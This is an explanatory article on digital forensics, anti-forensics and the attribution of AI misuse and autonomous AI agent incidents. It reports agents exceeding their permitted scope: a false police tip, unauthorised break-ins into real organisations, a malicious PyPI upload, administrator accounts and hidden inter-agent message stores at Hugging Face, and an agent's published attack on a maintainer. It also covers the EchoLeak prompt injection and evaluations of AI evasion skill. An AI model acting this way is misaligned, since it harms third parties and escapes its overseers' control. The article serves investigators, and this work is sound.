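# AI-assisted anti-forensics and the attribution of misuse and AI agent incidents

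## Digital evidence, attribution and the records AI agents leave

Digital forensics is the recovery and study of data from computers, networks and online services to establish what happened on them. Anti-forensics is the attempt to defeat this work by hiding, destroying or falsifying evidence, or by attacking the means of examining it. Both now involve artificial intelligence. People use language models to commit offences and sometimes to obscure the evidence afterwards, and AI agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps, with little human direction) have caused incidents without being told to. Investigators must establish what happened, which system did it and who is responsible.

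Attribution is a reasoned judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about which machine, model, person or organisation caused an event. The records behind it limit how reliable it can be, and they are rarely kept in one place.

### Where digital evidence comes from

Investigators draw on four main sources of evidence. The host, the computer on which something ran, holds files, log-in records and traces of the programs it executed. Network records show which addresses connected to which, and when. Cloud providers keep log-in records, usage figures and bills for each account. Third-party services, such as a website that received a form, keep their own records.

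One action usually leaves traces in several records held by different parties. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was in a test in which it made up and carried out tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police held the tip, which came through a public website about unsolved killings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic held the record of the run, including the instructions. These prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, a gap described in Anthropic's account, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude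 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes.

An investigator who had only the police record might have looked for someone in Philadelphia who had submitted a false tip. Anthropic's record alone would not have shown that the tip had gone to spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name the organisations involved, so the public learned the site's name from the police.

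Evidence of ordinary computer intrusions is also split among several holders. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which George, in Greece, attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen. Investigators can get the internet address of Karen's computer from the San Francisco machine. Only her internet provider can match that address to a subscriber, and it may be unable to if it kept the assignment logs too briefly or if many customers share one address. The next clue, malicious software that contacts an address in Greece, is on Karen's computer, which investigators need a warrant to search. If her computer were in another country, they would probably need help from that country's police.

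This scatter is a nuisance, but it also makes concealment harder, because wiping one machine leaves the records on the others. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave at each stage of their life, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) note that companies often sell data on users' behavior or have others collect it, so a third party may still have a copy after one holder deletes its own. The most useful copy is an independent record, which is a record of the same event on a system that the agent or suspect could not write to. Two logs on a machine the suspect controlled are much weaker evidence than two independent records, because the suspect could have altered both, though techniques such as hash chains, which tie each log entry to the one before, can make later changes detectable.

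### Levels of attribution

Lin distinguishes three things that attribution can identify: a machine, the person who set the intrusion in motion, and the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on why someone is asking. A network administrator who wants to stop an attack can often make do with the machine, while a prosecutor needs a person.

Agents call for a finer division, into five levels:

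- **Machine or account.** This is the address, server or user name from which the act came.
- **Model and agent instance.** A model is a trained network such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a great many agents may run on it at once. An instance is one particular run, with its own instructions, memory and tools. To know the model without the instance is a bit like knowing the make of the getaway car.
- **Person or operator.** The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, as distinct from the developer of its model.
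- **Organisation or state.** This is the body on whose behalf the person acted, if there was one.
- **Legal responsibility.** A court or regulator applies the law to whatever the other levels have established.

Attribution should distinguish an AI model's developer from its operator, though the two are easily confused. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute was running it and had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice. Saying "Anthropic's AI did it" correctly identifies the model but wrongly implies that Anthropic was operating it.

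The upper levels can remain in dispute even when the lower ones are settled beyond doubt. In Lin's scenario, George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer, who mentioned over dinner that a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble. Neither mentioned hacking. Investigators could identify every machine in the chain and have George in custody, and still disagree about whether Russia was responsible. Legal responsibility also doesn't always follow from the facts at the lower levels. In another of Lin's examples, network records prove that a supervisor's computer deleted a colleague's file, but she may have been tricked into doing it, in which case she bears no real responsibility for the harm.

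For an agent, the break between levels of attribution often comes earlier. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was public, as was its use of OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. In the "Forensics" instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used the GitHub activity to work out that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but little evidence of whether a person ordered the post, since someone could have given the instruction at the start and left the agent running.

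The operator later came forward anonymously, denied having ordered the attack, and said the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see all of its activity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown. In the later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He had no activity logs beyond GitHub, so the estimate is one victim's judgement, though it is usefully specific. The account responsible was known with certainty from the first day, but that was not enough to identify the model or the operator.

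### How an agent runs, and what a run leaves behind

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program, often called scaffolding, that carries out the actions the text specifies. The program gathers the standing instructions, the user's request, notes saved from earlier sessions and a description of the available tools, and sends them to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model returns text that may include reasoning and a tool call (a request to run a command or use a service). The program carries out the call, adds the result to the earlier material and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns text without a tool call.

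The model reaches websites only through the scaffolding, which runs on the operator's machine or a rented one. Each turn of the loop between the model and the scaffolding can leave traces where the model runs, on the machine running the scaffolding, and at the website.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for those marks in OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, had it perform a series of actions, copied the whole disk after each one, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The most informative record they found was the transcript, which contains a run's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Each tool call appears there as two entries with a shared identifier. The first gives the tool and the exact arguments, and the second gives the output, the time and whether an error occurred.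 The program's separate runtime log includes the same identifier, so an investigator can check the transcript against the log.

| Record | What it can show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Instructions, messages, actions and results, in order | The operator, or the company that hosts the agent |
| Reasoning text | How the model interpreted a request and why it chose a tool | The model provider, which may pass on only a summary |
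| Tool-call records | Exact commands or requests, with their outputs | The operator; the tool's owner may have a matching record |
| Host logs | Programs run, files changed, log-ins | The owner of the machine, or a cloud company |
| Network logs | Addresses contacted, and when | The operator's network staff, internet provider or cloud company |
| Provider's account records | Customer, usage, payment, sometimes full inputs and outputs | The model provider |
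| Traces at sites touched | Forms, uploads, new accounts, incoming connections | The owner of each site |

Some of these records are weaker evidence than they look. Reasoning text is the closest thing to a statement of intent and a good lead, but it does not prove intent. OpenClaw stores only what the provider sends, and Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries together with an encrypted form of the original. The text may also fail to match the process that produced the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) acknowledges this limit but still recommends keeping the text.

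Transcript labels can also mislead. When an OpenClaw agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript records the assignment as a message from the "user", although no human wrote it. An investigator who read that transcript first could attribute the order to the wrong party. With some models, the human user sees only the final answer, while the stored transcript also contains the reasoning and tool calls, so the user may not have known about everything in the file.

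OpenClaw's runtime logs last about a day before the program deletes them. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Approved customers could arrange for no storage at all. Billing and usage records are less detailed, but Staeves and colleagues point out that they may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot get access to the model. A model that runs entirely on someone's own computer leaves no such records with an outside provider, so investigators have to rely almost entirely on evidence from that computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) therefore examines the traces left by programs people use to run models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio.

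Even a complete set of files will not let anyone replay the event with certainty. OpenClaw does not permanently store the exact text sent to the model at each step, and the same input can produce different actions on different runs. A rerun with a different result therefore does not show that the original record is false.

### Misuse and autonomous incidents

An AI incident can be misuse, where a person directs the model towards the harm, or autonomous, where nobody asked for the harmful act. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covers both by defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. In Lin's account, traditional attribution generally begins only after investigators have concluded that somebody meant harm, so it excludes accidents. That order no longer works with agents, because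 an agent can break into a company by what amounts to an accident, and the company will still want to know whose agent it was.

In a misuse case, the investigator mainly has to establish who gave the instruction and what that person intended. The most important evidence is the prompts, account, payment and device, which can tie a person to a session. In an autonomous incident, the investigator has to identify the run, find what triggered the harmful step, and determine who gave the agent its access and who should have been monitoring it. The most important evidence for this is the agent's standing instructions, tool permissions and transcript.

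Sometimes only the operator of an AI agent can notice an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, begun after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The search found six runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had the transcripts, and PyPI and the owners of those systems were the natural places to look for independent traces.

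A transcript search can find incidents only in the transcripts it covers, though. This one missed a set of runs containing a fourth incident, which occurred in January and came to light in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Gruber and Hilgert propose a scale of autonomy that suits these incidents better than a yes or no: an action may be directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or impossible to classify. Claude was asked to break into a fictional company, not to attack real ones, and was wrongly told that it had no internet access. Most of what it did fits the second category best, at least until signs appeared that the targets were real. In the first incident, the model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised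 this in its reasoning and carried on, and the instruction explains less of what it did after that point.

The instruction can also come from a stranger. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would pass on the recipient's confidential data without the recipient doing anything. This is misuse, but the account and the agent both belong to the victim. The evidence pointing to the attacker would be the email and a log showing that the agent read it just before acting. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories on EchoLeak leave out the details needed to establish how and why the agent complied. Staeves and colleagues regard the link between an AI system's action and what prompted it as decisive, because an investigator cannot attribute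 the action to a person without it.

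## Recognising evidence that has been hidden, destroyed or falsified

People can interfere with every record described so far, and researchers have been classifying the ways they do it for about twenty years. Harris (2006) proposed a common definition of anti-forensics as "any attempts to compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". Wiping a disk makes evidence unavailable, while a false entry in a log leaves the log available but less useful, because it is now misleading.

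In *Anti-Forensics*, a set of slides from the same year, Rogers sorted the methods into four groups that most later work has kept. Data hiding preserves evidence but puts it out of the examiner's sight or reach, as with encryption or steganography, the concealment of a message inside an innocent-looking file. Artifact wiping destroys the traces that a computer accumulates in ordinary use. Trail obfuscation misleads the examiner with altered times, doctored logs or a disguised origin. The last group is attacks on the forensic tools and processes themselves. Harris divided the field a little differently and gave counterfeit evidence its own category, while Rogers's scheme includes it under trail obfuscation.

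Ten years later Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, catalogued 308 tools using Rogers's groups: 153 for hiding data, 113 for wiping it, 38 for obfuscating trails and four for attacking forensic tools. They found the tools by searching the web for popular anti-forensic software, so the counts reflect which tools were available rather than which ones offenders used. They also added a fifth group, "possible indications" of anti-forensics, for software and circumstances that have innocent uses but might point to concealment. The catalogued tools are hard to spot automatically, because only 423 of their 2,780 installation files were in the US government's reference library of known software.

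The newest reviews emphasise falsification. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 123 papers, of which 42 dealt with falsified or manipulated data, 29 with hiding and 19 with wiping. Okoye, Karim and colleagues, in a separate review with the same short title, covered 197 studies and found that fabrication was the most frequently mentioned technique, with 62% of the mentions dating from 2019 or later. They interpret this as a shift from erasure to deception. They may well be right, but a count of papers measures what researchers chose to study, which can differ from what offenders do.

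Okoye and colleagues also added a sixth group for concealment methods that depend on AI. All 18 studies in it concern images, video or audio, and 12 are about evading automated detectors. Neither review covers anything published after 2024, and Schneider and colleagues found no anti-forensics research on the investigation of AI systems. An agent that alters its own transcript fits well enough into the existing groups for wiping or falsification, but nobody designed those groups with agents in mind.

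### The signs that tampering leaves

Investigators seldom see tampering as it happens. They find a gap in a log, two sources that contradict each other, or a trace of the deletion, such as an entry recording that someone cleared the log. *Understanding Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order traces, which are contradictions within the altered data, from second-order traces, which are indirect marks left by the act of altering it. A browser's history and its stored copies of web pages both reflect a visit, so changing one can create a first-order trace by making it contradict the other. Signs that a wiping program ran are second-order traces.

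| Group | Sign it tends to leave | Independent record that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data hiding | Storage space nobody can account for; data that looks too random for its file type | The correspondent's copy, cloud backups, network records |
| Artifact wiping | A gap in a log; an entry recording its clearing; remains of the wiping program | Logs already copied to another machine; the provider's or recipient's records |
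| Trail obfuscation | Times or entry numbers out of order; sources that disagree | Mail servers, internet providers, the sites contacted |
| Attacks on tools and processes | A crash, an analysis that never finishes, two programs with different results | A sealed copy of the evidence, examined with different software |
| Ordinary software with innocent uses | Its presence, and little else | Purchase and installation records; an employer's list of standard software |

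An examiner who searches a disk and finds nothing cannot conclude that nothing was hidden there, although with encryption the examiner usually knows at least that something is out of reach. *Detection and Mitigation of Anti-Forensics Using Forensic Tools* (Hosgor, 2018), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested a selection of concealment programs by examining the results with standard forensic software. The programs' effectiveness "varied considerably". Encryption worked best, because nobody can analyse an encrypted file without the key, though one forensic program did flag the encrypted storage as suspicious. Three forensic programs recovered a word hidden in unused disk space on one test system, but a fourth missed it. Hiding one image inside another changed the statistical profile of the carrier image. These results somewhat overstate what an examiner would detect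 in practice, since Hosgor had hidden everything himself and knew what to look for.

Wiping removes evidence that would have decided between two explanations, including evidence that might have cleared the suspect, but it usually leaves traces. Geiger (2005) tested six commercial erasing products and found failures that could let an examiner recover significant evidence. Each product also left a distinctive pattern, which an examiner could use to identify it and work out where to look for remaining data. In Hosgor's tests thirteen years later, forensic software could not recover the contents of securely deleted files, but logs and folder names still showed that one of the programs had been used. In another test, he deleted every event log on a Windows machine, and the empty logs were a major sign of tampering.

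In 2024 police broke up Ghost, an encrypted messaging platform for organised crime that ran on modified phones with self-destructing messages and remote wiping. According to Okoye and colleagues, investigators still recovered critical evidence from the seized devices. Their review lists 93 remnants that survived deliberate concealment on phones, about half of them in apps' private storage and 14% in backups or the cloud, and concludes that concealment on phones rarely erases everything. The sample doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the remnants come from 18 studies and the review excluded nine others that reported no measurable remnants, so complete erasure could hardly have appeared in the results.

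Investigators also need to rule out innocent explanations before treating a gap in the records as strong evidence of tampering. Logs expire, as OpenClaw's do, and machines lose power. Investigators can compare the surviving records with what the same system normally keeps for the same period.

Trail obfuscation misleads investigators by changing the apparent order of events or the person they point to. Vanini and colleagues gave ten students a running Windows machine and two weeks to swap two events, so that a suspect would seem to have downloaded illegal material before learning that it was illegal. The order could show whether the suspect had criminal intent. The students worried about how many linked records they would have to change, and about databases whose internal order would contradict a new date. Three left the email records alone because an unaltered copy might survive somewhere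 they could not reach. The study covered only ten students and one scenario, but the students' reasoning supports the emphasis on independent records.

Inconsistent times do not prove tampering. Vanini and colleagues give the example of files dated January 1, 1970. Someone may have set that date on purpose, or the computer may never have set one, since many systems count time from that day. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) presents a framework that scores each source of evidence by how well it resists manipulation, which gives an examiner a reason to prefer one source when two disagree.

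Attacks on forensic tools can cast doubt on sound results as well as bad ones. Schneider and colleagues note in their 2026 review that discovering a flaw in a forensic tool can damage the credibility of its findings even if nobody ever exploited the flaw. Conlan and colleagues also count smear campaigns against investigators as this kind of attack. Rogers warned in 2006 that more automated tools are more susceptible to attack, and this now applies to evidence crafted to mislead an AI model that reads it. Some older anti-forensic methods have become less effective. When Hosgor disguised a small program by compressing it, all five forensic tools he tried detected that the file contained a program.

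### How often examiners catch a forgery

A series of experiments, most of them run at a German university, tested the common belief that digital evidence is easy to fake because changing a bit leaves no physical mark on it. Students altered a copy of a disk or of a computer's working memory to support a false story, and other participants then had to tell the forgeries from genuine copies. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018), students had to fake traces of a website visit that never took place. In *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020), they had to fake a network connection in a memory copy, and conference teams as well as students did the judging. In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022), students instead had to remove the traces of a real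 website visit.

| Task | Judges | Forgeries caught | Genuine copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a website visit to a disk | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Adding a connection to memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Adding a connection to memory | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Removing a website visit, first study | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Removing a website visit, repeat study | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
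| Removing a website visit, repeat study | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Planting evidence convincingly was hard, because a false visit or connection has to agree with everything else on the machine. Professionals found removals much harder to detect. When the forgers had added something, professionals judged 82% of the forgeries and 9% of the genuine copies to be forged, so that verdict was about nine times as likely for a forgery. When the forgers had removed something, the figures were 63% and 36%, so the verdict was less than twice as likely for a forgery and was very weak evidence of tampering. If one disk in twenty had been tampered with, more than nine in ten of the disks judged forged at these rates would be genuine.

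The comparison is imperfect because the professionals worked in teams, examining memory in one contest and disks in the other, and because students caught 19 of the 21 removals in the repeat study. Examiners in a court case would also have more time and other sources to check. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust an unsupported opinion that something is missing from a disk.

Freiling and Hösch found that detecting a forgery consistently took less effort than making one. This did not hold for every memory forgery in the 2020 experiments, some of which fooled the analysts and took longer to examine than to produce. Freiling and Hösch also note that investigators commonly consider tampering unlikely if there are no clear signs of it, it would have taken great effort, and there is no apparent suspect with the motive or skill. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate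 of effort, so anything that makes tampering easier weakens it.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Police routinely take one when they copy a disk so that they can show later that the copy has not changed. But hashes cannot reveal changes made before the first one was taken, which is when a suspect or a dishonest officer would have made them.

### Why false evidence is worse than missing evidence

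When evidence is missing, investigators usually know that a question remains open. False evidence can lead them to accept a wrong answer and stop looking elsewhere, and other records may expire in the meantime. The 2026 review by Schneider and colleagues includes two papers that showed how digital evidence could support a false alibi, in order to persuade lawyers not to rest a verdict on such evidence alone.

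The best-known case of planted evidence in a computer attack is Olympic Destroyer, malicious software that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that it hit the Games' network, the IT contractor Atos, a supplier of ski-resort software and two hotels. Security companies soon noticed similarities to the work of Chinese hacking groups and Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

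Some of the similarities were poor evidence of who wrote Olympic Destroyer. It erased files in nearly the same way as earlier software from BlueNoroff, a part of Lazarus, but analysts at the security company Kaspersky called such similar code "no more than a weak link" on its research site, Securelist. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* explains that programmers, including attackers, build on other people's code, so two groups can take the same piece from the same source. Attackers may also copy a rival's features to mislead analysts.

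The next clue, the Rich header in the file-wiping component, looked far stronger. Windows programs often carry this block of data, which records the tools used to build them. The header was identical to one in BlueNoroff's software, and SecurityWeek reported that it matched no other file in Kaspersky's database. An analyst with only the malicious file and a collection of older samples could have blamed North Korea with some confidence.

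Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* reports that Kaspersky's analysts also had administrative access to an affected server in a Pyeongchang hotel, and that what they found on site did not fit Lazarus. One of them, Igor Soumenkov, went back to the headers. A Rich header only describes how someone built a program, so an analyst can check the description against the program itself. Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports that a manual check of each feature showed that they did not match the code. The attackers had forged the header to imitate Lazarus. It was worth forging because it was unique to one group and therefore persuasive.

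Exposing the false flag removed the best reason for blaming Lazarus, but it did not identify the attackers. In March 2018 Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question, though it noted that the attackers' choice of hosting and privacy services resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. Rascagneres and Lee, in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, had already judged the evidence contradictory and doubted that anyone could attribute such an attack from software alone, without traditional intelligence work. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years later. CCDCOE's cyber law reference entry, *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, lists the British statement among its sources.

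A false flag can still help an attacker after analysts have recognised it. Rascagneres and Lee warned that the real culprit can cite other people's mistaken attributions when denying the accusation. The Cipher Brief's *False Flags in Cyberspace* argues that attackers may be trying to weaken public confidence in any attribution, and with it the political will to respond. They may not be trying to fool intelligence services, which have sources beyond the technical evidence.

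### Privacy and the question of intent

Most of the techniques that frustrate investigators also protect people who have done nothing wrong. Seven of the 123 papers in the 2026 review by Schneider and colleagues were about protection from surveillance, and the review lists journalists, activists and members of minorities among the people who need it. In some countries the authorities can compel people to hand over their encryption keys, and some systems let users plausibly deny that hidden data exists. Some researchers attack forensic tools to find and fix their weaknesses, as security researchers do with ordinary software. Only four of the 123 papers discussed the ethics of anti-forensics.

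Whether such uses count as anti-forensics depends on the definition. Conlan and colleagues deliberately included technology that was not designed to obstruct investigations, such as the encryption built into phones. Their example was an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, set to erase itself after too many wrong passcodes. Schneider and colleagues disagree with this definition, although they used it to select their papers. They argue that phones now encrypt data by default, so its use is not evidence of the owner's purpose. In their view, a hacker who runs a program to delete log files is practising anti-forensics, but a cloud company that deletes old files to save money is not, even though it makes investigation harder.

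If anti-forensics is defined without a test of intent, nearly everyone with a modern phone is practising it, and the term is no longer useful as an accusation. But an examiner sees the effect first and may never learn the purpose. Purpose is especially hard to establish with an AI agent, which might delete files at the end of a task to hide them or because its instructions called for tidying up. It is safer for a forensic report to state the loss of evidence as a finding and to argue for intent separately, from evidence such as the timing of a deletion or a departure from the system's usual behaviour. Encryption on a journalist's laptop would not be evidence of intent, because an examiner would expect to find it there whether or not the journalist had anything to do with the offence.

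## Judging how much AI adds to concealment

Investigators who rule out tampering because it would have taken too much effort or skill have a weaker argument if AI can supply both. It is hard to judge how far AI already does this, because most public evidence concerns breaking into computers, which is a different skill from leaving no trace.

Evading detection also differs from anti-forensics: the first means setting off no alarm during an attack, and the second means defeating the examination afterwards. An intruder can manage one without the other, since an attack that triggers no alarm may still leave a full record in logs that nobody has read yet. Nearly all the public tests measure evasion of detection, so they give only indirect evidence of whether AI can defeat a forensic examiner.

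### Four ways AI could help

Hiding evidence has usually required knowing which records a system keeps. A language model can give some of that knowledge to people who lack it, and some of them have asked for it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on a Google list of more than 12,000 instances in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. The paper's examples include requests for help analysing the software that companies use to detect intruders, but the list doesn't record whether the help worked.

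More recently, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but it says the tools involved give attackers no new capability, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency while leaving their goals much the same. Because AI makes skill easier to acquire, investigators have more suspects to consider, and careful concealment is weaker evidence of an expert than it used to be.

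AI could also help keep tampered records consistent, which the students in the tampering experiments found so hard. An agent could in principle look for every record of an event and change them all to match, without getting tired or forgetting one. No published case or test seems to show an agent doing this.

In the nearest real example, however, AI agents left many traces. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there. On its own systems, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used to leave each other messages. But the agents were trying to solve a test, and nobody had told them to hide. These traces are evidence of what agents leave behind by default, and an agent told to clean up might leave much less.

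Reaching more machines also creates new traces, because an agent has to get into each machine before it can change the records there.

A third possibility is that attackers use AI to write code and text that lack their own habits. Analysts connect attacks partly through reused code, recurring mistakes and turns of phrase, and these links could disappear if a model wrote everything afresh. Models can write new attack software in tests. The model Rodriguez and colleagues evaluated succeeded in 30% of attempts at malware development, and much stronger models have since built their own tools during a simulated attack. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that people have used AI to write more persuasive fraudulent business emails, but the aim was to fool the recipient, not to hide the writer's identity. The public evidence does not establish that machine-written code or text has defeated attribution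 in a real case.

Even if it did, the loss to investigators would be limited. Kaspersky already treated similar code as weak evidence of a link in the Olympic Destroyer case, and new code does not hide the servers, accounts and payments behind an attack. A model's code may also have recognizable patterns, which could help identify the model but not the person using it. In many current attacks, the code doesn't show the attacker's habits because the attacker didn't write it. Martin reports that the NCSC described attackers using ready-made agent software designed for security testing, and software that many unrelated groups share is little help in identifying any one of them.

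Finally, an agent might act faster than an organisation can collect its logs. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that agents can act quickly. On July 11 and 12, agents went from running code in one small part of the platform to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines, in under 13 hours. OpenAI received the alert that started its response on July 19. It found evidence of a connection with Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in.

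The delay occurred even though records existed. A monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network on June 27, and staff traced the activity to a test of the same kind but decided that they did not need to stop it. The agents therefore acted faster than the people who might have responded. An agent acting faster than log collection is for now only a plausible worry, since it would have to gain control of a machine and alter its logs before copies reached safe storage. Log expiry seems the more ordinary danger, because an attack can be over in hours and short-lived logs may be gone before anyone notices it.

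### Tests that score stealth separately

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that evaluations concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected evasion. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from a private collection, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had 30 turns of one command each to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11 of the 50.

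Of the four groups of skills, the model did best at what the researchers called operational security, which covers avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting to circumstances. It succeeded 40% of the time, against about 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities and 11% for gathering information. This is the closest that any of these evaluations comes to measuring anti-forensics, but it has no separate score for avoiding attribution. The researchers suggest that these challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands. If so, the 40% may reflect the kind of task more than skill at concealment.

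They also asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 well-known attacks without AI. The researchers considered evasion mainly relevant to two stages, installing software on the target and controlling it remotely, which the experts estimated took about 3% and 6% of the total resources on average. Preparing the attack software took 36%. By those figures, help with evasion would save a skilled attacker rather little. It could matter more to a beginner who doesn't know how to evade detection at all. The survey did not cover the resources needed to falsify evidence afterwards.

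A newer evaluation measured stealth and break-in skill on the same models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave OpenAI's models short tasks in attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. The scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* appear below beside those from Google DeepMind.

| Evaluation | Model | Evasion or operational security | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Attacking a network |
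|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 40% | 6% | No separate score |
| Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 85% | 94% |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The two evaluations used different tasks, so the 2025 and 2026 rows do not form a trend. Irregular's two rows are comparable, and they are the best public evidence that stealth and break-in skill can develop separately. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than its predecessor at getting in but essentially no better at evasion. In Irregular's longer scenarios, which require a complete operation, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

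The evasion score is based on few tasks, however, since all three areas together had only 22. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, and because it never failed in the other two areas, the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. A couple of unusually hard problems could therefore account for much of the flat score. Irregular also does not say in its summary what the model had to evade. Rodriguez and colleagues used a category with the same name for tasks that involve working undetected by security software, which is a different task from deceiving an examiner who has weeks and a copy of the disk.

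Developers' own danger thresholds do not measure how much AI adds to concealment. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk "Critical", its highest level, if the model can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Neither condition requires the model to go unnoticed. A "Critical" rating is a serious finding about attack capability, but investigators should not treat it as evidence that the model can hide its activity.

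### What the Zero Energy result can support

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This result is easy to misread as evidence that the models would also be hard to catch.

Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it has no weak route planted by the designers for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five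 hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Progress had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish AISI's easier network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than intended. Most importantly for concealment, the network had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection on a live network.

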